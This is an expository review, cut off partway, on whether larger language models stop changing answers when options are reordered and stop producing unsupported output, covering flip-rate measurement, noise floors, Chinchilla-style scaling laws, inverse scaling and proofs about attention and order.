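# Does making language models larger remove order-sensitivity and grounding failures, and how much does inference design matter?

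## What order-sensitivity, grounding and inference design mean

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots and most other text-generating systems run on such models. Developers have made the models far larger over the years, and larger models answer correctly more often on average. Two failures have persisted long enough to raise doubts about whether size alone will remove them. Order-sensitivity is a change in a model's answer when someone reorders material whose order shouldn't matter, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. A grounding failure is output that isn't supported by what it should be based on, whether a supplied document or the facts of the world. Both failures may also depend on inference design, which is how people run a model after its training ends.

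### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

The software first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any accompanying documents into a sequence called the context. The network uses the context to score every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin with a vocabulary of four words, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A decoding rule then picks one token. The software adds it to the end of the context and runs the network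 again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, changes these probabilities by dividing every score by τ before the scores are converted to probabilities. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so sampling at a temperature near zero is nearly the same as greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

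The network receives its input as an ordered sequence, so option A followed by option B is a different input from B followed by A. The procedure above does not guarantee the same output for both.

### Order-sensitivity

Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the same question twice. A parent describes a son who builds a Lego castle by following the instructions and a daughter who designs a Lego garden to go with it, and asks which child is smarter. The model picked the son when the options were "a) my son b) my daughter" and the daughter when they were swapped. It chose the letter "a" both times, but its answer still changed because, as Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, a model that replies "A" under every ordering selects a different option each time. Guan and colleagues add that a result like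 this could mislead researchers into a discussion of gender bias. However, they made only one call per ordering, which weakens the demonstration because a second call with the same ordering might also have given a different answer.

Order should matter in a recipe, a story or a proof, but not among answer options or independent documents that each bear on a question. Guan and colleagues mention drug prescriptions and machine assembly as settings where order-sensitivity could do harm, but the sequence there is often part of the meaning, so a changed answer may be right. Multiple-choice options can also depend on their order. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 78 questions with options such as "all of the above" in their sample from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, had to exclude 52 of the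 70 questions taken from one image benchmark because the question or its options referred to images by position. A study that doesn't check for such questions will count some correct behavior as failure.

Prompt sensitivity is broader than order-sensitivity. It includes any case where a model's answer changes because the prompt's wording, format or order changed while its meaning stayed the same, even if the change was only extra spaces or a switch from plain text to JSON. Guan and colleagues use "prompt formatting" and "order dependency" almost interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. Reordering leaves the wording of every item intact, so wording cannot explain the result. If an experimenter rewords and reorders a prompt at the same time, it is impossible to tell which change affected the answer.

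Position bias is a systematic preference for material in a given place, such as the first option. A model can be order-sensitive without position bias if its changes of answer are spread evenly across positions. Ok and colleagues prove that, in tests where every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of the model's letter choices over the whole benchmark equals the share of questions whose answer changes, multiplied by the unevenness among those questions alone. This is because a question whose answer stays on one option adds one choice to each letter, which creates no unevenness. A bias score for a whole benchmark can therefore improve while just as many answers depend on order. Hanna and Feng observed something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B. When they told the model to reason before answering, the spread in its accuracy across positions of the correct option fell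 from 5.56 points to 0.81, but more than half of its answers still changed under reordering.

### The flip rate and the noise floor

The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes across the orderings tested. Suppose a study asks 1,000 questions in two orders and 200 answers change, a flip rate of 20%. Suppose also that 80 answers change when the experimenter simply runs the identical input again. That 8% is the noise floor, and only the excess of 12 points is evidence about order. Paruchuri and colleagues write the same subtraction as

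Δ(order) = flip rate (reordered) − flip rate (same order).

They read the result as an estimate of extra instability. The estimate does not identify 120 particular questions that flipped because of their order, and it can be negative where noise dominates.

Some noise remains even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of it to the way servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch can change how the hardware groups its arithmetic, and therefore how it rounds. This slightly changes the tokens' scores, so the model may pick a different token when two are nearly tied. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured the effect by sending a server the same requests in a different order, without changing their text. About 6% of answers on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, changed between right and wrong, compared with 0.3%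 to 0.4% on MMLU. Every output stayed the same when the server used software that computes each request identically regardless of what else is in the batch. The noise floor therefore depends on the task and the serving setup, so a study cannot reuse a figure measured on a different task or setup.

The two rates in the subtraction must also come from the same number of calls. A model that ignores order completely might still give its usual answer to a question 90% of the time and one particular alternative the other 10%. Two calls would then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, while six calls would include at least one disagreement with probability 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶, or about 47%. Comparing six orderings with two calls that use the same ordering would therefore show a false order effect of about 29 points.

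When Ok and colleagues tested the closed model gpt-6-luna on MMLU, its answers to 34% of questions changed at least once across four orderings. But two calls with the same ordering disagreed on 16.8% of questions, compared with 21.0% for two calls with different orderings, so changing the order added about 4 percentage points of disagreement.

### Why steady accuracy can hide flips

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in the original order. After a reshuffle, 10 answers go from right to wrong, 10 go from wrong to right, and 5 change from one wrong option to another. Accuracy is still 70%, but the flip rate is 25%. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in average accuracy, and changes between wrong answers don't affect it.

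Flip rate and accuracy can also respond differently to an intervention. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini write a free-text answer to each MMLU question before seeing any options, and then had a model match that text to an option. The flip rate fell by 7.6 points from about 20%, while accuracy did not change detectably. A low flip rate also doesn't prove that a model is correct, since the model may give the same wrong answer under every ordering or decline every question.

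Accuracy, however, limits how often a model can flip, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. If a test presents each question in K orderings and overall accuracy is A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A), because each question that flips has at least one wrong answer. With four orderings and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. A larger model that answers more questions correctly may therefore have a lower flip rate partly because its cap is lower. Ok and colleagues checked whether this cap explained the pattern in their 41 models. On four-option tests with accuracy at or below 75%, where the cap imposes no limit, flips still became less common as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.88). Flips were also concentrated on questions whose two leading options were close in probability, which suggests that uncertainty contributes to flipping beyond the effect of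 the cap.

### Faithfulness errors and factual errors

Grounding failures differ by what the output should be based on. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness error as output that is inconsistent with the supplied source, whether or not it is true, and a factual error as a false claim, whatever the source contains. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and a summary that places it in Rome. That summary makes both errors, but a slightly different example could contain only one.

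| Supplied document | Model's output | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris. | The tower is in Rome. | No | No |
| The tower is in Rome. | The tower is in Rome. | Yes | No |
| The tower is in Rome. | The tower is in Paris. | No | Yes |
| The tower is in Paris. | The tower is in Paris and opened in 1889. | No, the date is an addition | Yes |

The task determines whether an answer should be judged against a supplied document or against the facts. A summary of a contract should give the contract's actual terms, including any mistakes in them. If a trivia question comes with no documents, the answer can only be judged on whether it is factually correct.

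"Hallucination" is the common word for both failures, but papers define it differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for confident, plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it. The phrase "extrinsic hallucination" is used even less consistently. In *Theoretical Foundations* it means a claim that goes beyond the supplied text, but in *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) it means a failure to reproduce knowledge from the training data.

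*The Map of Misbelief* also objects to the split between faithfulness and factuality because it confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. The objection is fair if the aim is to find causes, but a benchmark that tracks whether errors decrease needs a fixed standard for judging them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the chosen definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Hallucination rates from two benchmarks may therefore not describe the same thing. Grading also adds errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an exact-match test will mark a valid answer wrong if the reference list lacks that form of it.

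Abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or an "I don't know", complicates the count further. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while another gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 40. The first is more accurate but makes eight times as many false statements. A report of factual reliability needs the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions.

### Model size and inference design

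A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel subnetworks and a routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model might have 100 billion parameters in total and use 10 billion, called the active parameters, for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines most of the computation per token. This model has more total parameters than a dense model with 30 billion but fewer active ones, so a claim about size has to state which count it uses.

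Inference is the running of a finished model, and inference design covers every choice about that running that leaves the parameters alone:

- the arrangement of the context
- the decoding rule and the number of samples
- retrieval, which means searching for relevant documents and placing them in the context
- access to tools such as a calculator
- any checking of the answer, and rules for when to abstain

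Some of these choices use more computation while the model is answering, for example on longer reasoning or more samples, which researchers call test-time compute. Post-training is the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on next-token prediction. It changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so a post-trained model that flips less than its predecessor has improved without any change in size or inference design.

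*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters was more sensitive to option order when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The test gave the model two-option questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and then swapped the options. With this "thinking" setting enabled, between 40% and 67% of answers flipped, depending on the category of question. With it disabled, 18% to 27% flipped. The parameters were identical in both runs, so the difference came from the inference setting.

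### Bigger models and newer models

Two similar order-sensitivity results, one for a 2023 model and one for a 2026 model, don't show the effect of scale or a lack of progress, because the studies used different measures. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* reports a sensitivity gap of 13.1% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That gap is the difference between the best and worst accuracy that reordering can produce. Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models in May 2026, on tests that include images, and the best one changed its answer at least once in six orderings on 13.4% of items.

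Even a shared measure would not isolate the effect of size, because developers also changed the training data and post-training between the two dates. Jurafsky and Martin note that modern models produce chains of reasoning by default, which is a change in test-time compute. Outsiders often do not know the parameter counts of closed models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that missing information about how companies build and deploy models threatens the conclusions researchers draw from them. Experimenters also cannot always equalize the settings. Paruchuri and colleagues found that the reasoning interfaces of Anthropic and OpenAI reject a temperature setting.

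Comparing sizes within one model family, whose members share a training recipe, comes closer to isolating the effect of size, but inference settings can still differ. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen3.5 models with 16-bit numbers and compressed the 27-billion-parameter version to 4 bits, presumably to fit it on a single graphics processor. Compression is an inference choice that can change answers. In *Exact on Paper*, storing parameters in 8 bits changed whether 2.6% of MMLU answers were correct, several times the noise floor.

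### The two questions

The first question is whether F(N), the failure rate at N parameters, tends to zero as N grows or levels off above zero. This assumes a fixed inference design and a fixed rule for how training data grows with the model. For order-sensitivity, F(N) is the failure rate after subtracting noise. A falling failure rate is consistent with both answers. For example, flip rates might be 40%, 22% and 13% at three model sizes, each ten times the last. A curve that shrinks by 43% at every step fits those points almost perfectly and tends to zero. A curve that halves its distance to a permanent floor of 4% at every step also fits them. At the next size, the two curves predict 7.4% and 8.5%, a difference that few experiments could detect.

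The second question is whether the failure rate changes by more than the noise floor when the inference design varies and the parameters stay fixed. Answering one question does not answer the other. A failure might vanish in the limit of large models but still depend heavily on inference settings at every size that is practical to run, or its rate might level off at a value that those settings determine.

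## Scaling laws: what they measure and what they leave out

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a language model will do from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers train many models of different sizes, record a score for each and fit a curve to the scores. If the curve holds beyond the models used to fit it, it predicts a larger model's score before anyone trains that model. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that the score is almost always the model's loss. Loss doesn't measure how often a model's answer flips when its input is reordered, or how often the model makes false statements.

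Loss measures how well a model predicts existing text. For each token, the loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for" has a loss of 0.82 if the next word is "all". If the next word is "that", which had a probability of 0.08, the loss is 2.53. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

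### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. When training data was plentiful, the loss followed a power law, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N therefore reduces the loss by about 5%. Under this formula, the loss keeps falling toward zero as N grows, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

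They also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found instead that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Parameter count was therefore a poor guide to a model's quality, even when training compute was equal.

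The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is now the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

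The constants first published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colors in one of the original charts and refitted the formula, getting constants that matched the points much better. The original team had averaged the fitting error over its runs instead of summing it, which made the fitting software stop too early. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, so the practical advice did not change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice to be robust.

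### What ten times more parameters buys

The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The parameter term is 482.01/(10^10)^0.3478 = 0.160 at 10 billion parameters and 0.072 at 100 billion.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Floor E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 1.817 | 2.13 |
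| 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.072 | 0.153 | 1.817 | 2.04 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.817 | 1.96 |

Increasing model size alone lowers the loss by 0.088 nats, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by about 9%. Each further tenfold increase in N removes 55% of the remaining parameter term but leaves E unchanged, because E does not depend on N.

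E includes uncertainty about wording, so it would stay above zero even if a model never stated a falsehood. A model that always names France's capital correctly may still be unable to predict whether a writer will put "Paris is the capital of France" or "France's capital is Paris." E is therefore not an error rate, and a positive value does not prove that some errors will never go away.

The value of E is also poorly known. The original fit gave 1.693, which differs from the corrected value by more than the gain from ten times more parameters. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.22, while a more flexible formula that fitted slightly better gave a floor of zero.

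### How far the curves can be extended

Many developers train every model in a series on the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this makes the fitted law fragile. If D = kN for every model, both shrinking terms depend only on N. If α and β are also nearly equal, as they are in the Chinchilla fits, the formula is close to

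L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The data determine the sum in brackets but barely constrain A and B separately. A fit like this may forecast larger models well if they keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but it can't show the effect of increasing size alone while the amount of data stays fixed.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, to compare two ways of choosing training runs for fitting scaling laws. One used 12 fixed ratios of data to model size, and the other used a grid in which size and data varied independently. Fits to the grid predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, but these are far from independent tests because they reuse the same training runs with different random seeds for the fitting. On ten public collections of training runs, some with models above 1 billion parameters, the more varied designs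 predicted better only about half the time. The choice of design still matters considerably in practice. On Wikipedia text, one design implied that ten times the compute calls for a model 2.3 times larger, and the other implied 4.8 times.

Different curves can also fit the same data almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that matched four published series of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit, but in a synthetic example, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

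Long extrapolations sometimes succeed. *Meta Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a suite of 88 training runs that share one recipe. The largest held-out run used 333 times the compute of any run used for fitting. The Delphi team's forecast missed the loss of the held-out runs by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149 nats. The Chinchilla error is larger than the 0.088 nats calculated above, although the two figures come from different test text.

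Careful training seems to explain part of the difference between good and bad forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many hyperparameter settings, such as learning rates, they tried for each model size. With 4 settings per size they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one from models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters. They argue that small models are unusually sensitive to these settings. A researcher who tunes small models badly may wrongly conclude that there is no scaling law.

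### From loss to task performance

Predicting a model's performance on a task from its loss is less reliable than predicting the loss itself. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a question-answering test.

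Evidence is mixed on whether models with the same loss have the same capabilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that they do if trained on the same data, whatever their size or architecture. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Both findings could be true, since models with equal loss may differ in capability when their training data or methods differ. Even if Mayilvahanan's result holds, predicting performance on a task requires knowing the curve that connects it to loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that post-training can shift task performance substantially while pretraining compute stays the same.

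*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts accuracy more directly, without relying on loss. It gives small models part of the solution as a hint, fits one formula to their accuracy at every hint level, and uses that formula to predict how larger models will do with no hint. However, it still predicts average accuracy.

### Why a lower average does not settle either failure

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 two-option questions twice, once with the options in each order. Each model gives a probability of 0.9 to the option it picks and 0.1 to the other.

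| | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy | Loss | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.545 | 0% |
| Unsteady model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0.545 | 40% |

Average loss doesn't reveal flips any more than average accuracy does. Both models give 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones with the same confidence, so they have the same average loss. The unsteady model can even have the lower loss. If it gives its chosen option a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, its loss falls to 0.500, below that of the steady model, but it still flips on 40 questions.

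A serious grounding error may depend on a single token. Suppose a model summarizes a contract in 1,000 tokens, and the probability it assigns to the correct price falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on that token rises by 2.2 nats, but the average over the summary rises by only 0.0022. The tenfold increase in parameters considered above lowers average loss by 40 times that amount. A larger model could therefore predict ordinary wording better, get several more figures wrong and still have a lower loss. A model also lowers its loss by predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

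A clean trend in average performance can also hide differences between kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track these gaps between test distributions.

### What a scaling law for reliability would have to measure

A scaling law for order-sensitivity would have to fit the flip rate itself, after subtracting noise. The simplest form would be F(N) = F∞ + a/N^γ, where N is model size and F∞ is the flip rate that remains however large the model becomes. Fitting it would require measuring both the flip rate and the noise floor for every model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) likewise measures stability under irrelevant changes separately from stability over repeated runs. Each model's accuracy should also be recorded, because it limits how often the model can flip.

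The flip rate is the same whether one of six answers changes or three do. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a finer measure, the share of prompt variants that produce a model's most common answer to a question. If five of six variants agree, the score is 0.83.

A scaling law for grounding would need separate curves for correct answers, false answers and abstentions, and separate tests with and without supplied documents. Both kinds of law would need models from one family, with data and size varied independently. They would also need tests under more than one inference design, because otherwise F∞ might reflect a particular prompt or decoding rule instead of the models.

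Small test sets also make it hard to tell such curves apart. The two hypothetical curves described earlier differed by only 1.1 percentage points at the next model size. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a rate near 8% is about 0.9 points. About 10,000 questions would reduce it to 0.3. Given the experience with loss curves, researchers should also report every value of F∞ that fits about equally well, not just the best one.

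Some studies have measured how robustness or consistency changes with model size. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) fitted a scaling law to search models' robustness on unfamiliar data and found that robustness changed more gradually with size than ordinary search quality did. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on paraphrased questions. The larger models were more accurate and more consistent, but considerable instability remained even when the models reasoned at length. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent relation between stability and parameter count across 12 models. It ranked the models by nominal size, so differences in training could have hidden an effect of size.

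### When larger models do worse

Larger models have done worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling, so the assumption above that reliability improves with size, even if slowly, does not always hold. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, reported 11 datasets with this pattern, collected through a public prize contest. One of these tasks, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), asks whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the worked examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. Larger models more often judged the bet by its outcome instead of its odds. Larger models at the time also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, according to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025).

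Many of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 contest tasks, and on six of them performance at first fell as models grew, then recovered. Adding one worked example to the prompt made every inverse trend flat or U-shaped. A downward trend among small models was therefore no better a guide to large models than an upward one, and changing the inference design could remove it.

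Inverse scaling still appears in recent work on text. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems on which larger models did worse, which made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The reported effect is very large, but any effect calculated only from the problems that showed this pattern would look large.

The most thorough recent search for inverse scaling covers models that read images as well as text. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave 29,386 questions to each of 19 open models from four families, with 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. The models used greedy decoding and answered without written reasoning. The researchers compared every pair of models in a family on each subtask, such as organic chemistry. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model answered at least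 5 more questions correctly than the larger one on a subtask with at least 20 questions.

Saxena and colleagues found that the smaller model won by 5 or more points in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), while the larger model was ahead in 74.8%. After correction for the number of comparisons, only 16 of the 375 remained statistically significant, against 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model was significantly better. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in each family with more than two sizes, the smaller one won by 5 or more points in 9 of 666 comparisons. These results are much stronger evidence of occasional setbacks on particular skills, mostly between neighboring sizes, than of a general decline.

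Some cases depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. In the strongest case, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 84% of a set of visual jigsaw questions, while a model with 30 billion solved 60%. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it has fewer active parameters than the Qwen model it lost to. Requiring the larger model to have at least twice the active parameters leaves 239 cases, or 2.9% of the remaining comparisons.

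Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the smaller model's median advantage from 8 questions to zero, but 96 cases persisted. The advantage shrank partly because the smaller models became less accurate. Some shrinkage was also expected, because cases picked for a large difference in one test tend to show a smaller one in the next.

To check whether option order could explain the results, Saxena and colleagues took six of the ten strongest cases, all from BLINK, a test of visual perception, and reran both models with the options reversed or rotated. The smaller model stayed ahead in all 11 reorderings. In one jigsaw case, however, reversing the options cut its lead from 30 questions to 9, mainly because the larger model's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Rerunning the original order on different hardware also changed the leads, by up to 11 questions. The check left out the weaker cases,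 where a change that large could erase many of the leads, since 183 of the 375 cases rest on a lead of only 5 to 7 questions.

In three of the cases checked, the larger model did worse than guessing. In one, an InternVL model with 30 billion parameters never scored above 8% on four-option questions about image forensics. In the other two, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered two-option questions about several views of a scene, scoring 24% in the original order and 29% with the options reversed. Position bias can't explain this, because a model that always picked the same letter would have gone from 24% to 76%. The smaller models scored about what guessing would give in all three cases, so their lead shows a consistent error in the larger model and isn't evidence that they had a skill it had lost.

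## Mathematical results on what scale can and cannot remove

Fitted curves often can't show whether a failure rate falls toward zero or levels off above it as models grow. A proof can settle this without extrapolation, but only for models and tasks that meet its assumptions. Several proofs bear on order-sensitivity and grounding failures, but few of them include the number of parameters as a variable, even though people cite some of them as limits on scaling.

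### Why a language model is sensitive to order at all

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from layers. Each layer updates every token's representation, a list of numbers, and uses attention to bring in information from other tokens. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, and softmax converts the scores into weights. The token's new representation is the weighted average of the values.

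None of these steps uses a token's position in the sequence. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves what follows from this. Let the rows of a matrix X be the token representations, and let P be a matrix that reorders those rows.

1. The network computes queries, keys and values row by row, so Q, K and V become PQ, PK and PV.
2. The table of scores S = QKᵀ becomes PSPᵀ, which contains the same numbers with rows and columns rearranged.
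3. Softmax works on each row separately, so the table of weights A becomes PAPᵀ.
4. The output becomes PAPᵀPV, which equals PAV because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

Reordering the input therefore only reorders the output, and each token gets the same new representation whatever its position. The rest of a layer processes tokens one at a time, which preserves this property. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result by induction to every later layer, so a network of this kind treats its input as an unordered set, however deep it is.

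A model that ignored word order would be a poor language model, because it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same input. Real models have two features that introduce order. Position encodings alter each query and key according to the token's place. A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the model can't use the tokens it is being trained to predict. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces position bias to these two features, since the other parts of the network give a document the same representation wherever it appears.

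The mask introduces order even without position encodings. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention lacks the reordering property above, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work that successfully trained masked models without encodings. In a toy example of the mechanism, documents A and B have values 0 and 1, and a question Q that follows them has value 0. Each token gives equal weight to itself and every token before it.

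| | Order A, B, Q | Order B, A, Q |
|---|---|---|
| A after one layer | 0 | 0.50 |
| B after one layer | 0.50 | 1 |
| Q after one layer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Q after two layers | 0.28 | 0.61 |

After one layer, Q has the same value in both orders, but the values of A and B change with the order because only the later of the two attends to the other. The next layer averages these values, so Q then depends on the order.

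### What a larger model could still learn

Models of every size have a mask, position encodings or both, so adding parameters doesn't make the output independent of order. A model has to learn that independence, or its designers have to build it in, as in *Set-LLM* (2025).

Transformers can in principle ignore the order of documents. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves that when an attention head scores tokens by content alone, reordering the earlier tokens leaves the output unchanged. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a broader result from 2020 that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, including functions that ignore document order. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training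 will find them or that the model would be a practical size.

The causal mask rules out one way of achieving order-independence. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025), a model receives a shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle, and has to restore the original order. The masked models in this setup can't do this because information cannot flow from later tokens to earlier ones. Removing the mask raised accuracy from random guessing to nearly perfect. A masked model may therefore be unable to sort its documents in place, but a token that comes after all of them can still combine their contents.

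Training also puts some pressure on a model to ignore irrelevant order. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other. Its average loss is 0.40 nats, while a model that gave 0.7 in both orders would have a loss of 0.36. Chlon, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, prove more generally that averaging a model's predictions over orderings never increases its expected loss. But the gain in this example is only 0.04 nats, and there is no such pressure if the training data always present the material in the same order.

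A model can have a flip rate of zero even if order affects its probabilities. If an option has a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.74 in another, greedy decoding picks it both times. An answer flips only when the effect of order is larger than the leading option's margin, so a larger model could flip less because order affects it less or because its margins are wider.

### A test that an order-independent learner must pass

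A prompt can contain a series of observations from which a model predicts the next one. If the observations are independent draws from one source, their order carries no information. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable when every ordering of the same observations has the same probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property:

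p(Z_{n+1} = z | z_1, …, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | z_1, …, z_n) for every k ≥ 1.

Here z_1 to z_n are the observations so far, and Z_{n+k} is the outcome k steps ahead. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which results are known for the first 50 of 100 patients. Patients 51 and 100 have the same relation to the known results, so the model should give both the same chance of recovery. The model can first invent results for patients 51 to 99, but these add no evidence, so on average they should not change the prediction for patient 100. If the average prediction does change, the model's distribution is not exchangeable.

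A learner can pass the test even if order affects its predictions. Suppose a learner starts with a prediction of 0.5 and moves it halfway toward each new outcome, with 1 for recovery and 0 for failure to recover. It passes because outcomes generated from its own predictions don't change the prediction on average. Yet a recovery followed by a failure takes the prediction to 0.375, and the reverse order takes it to 0.625.

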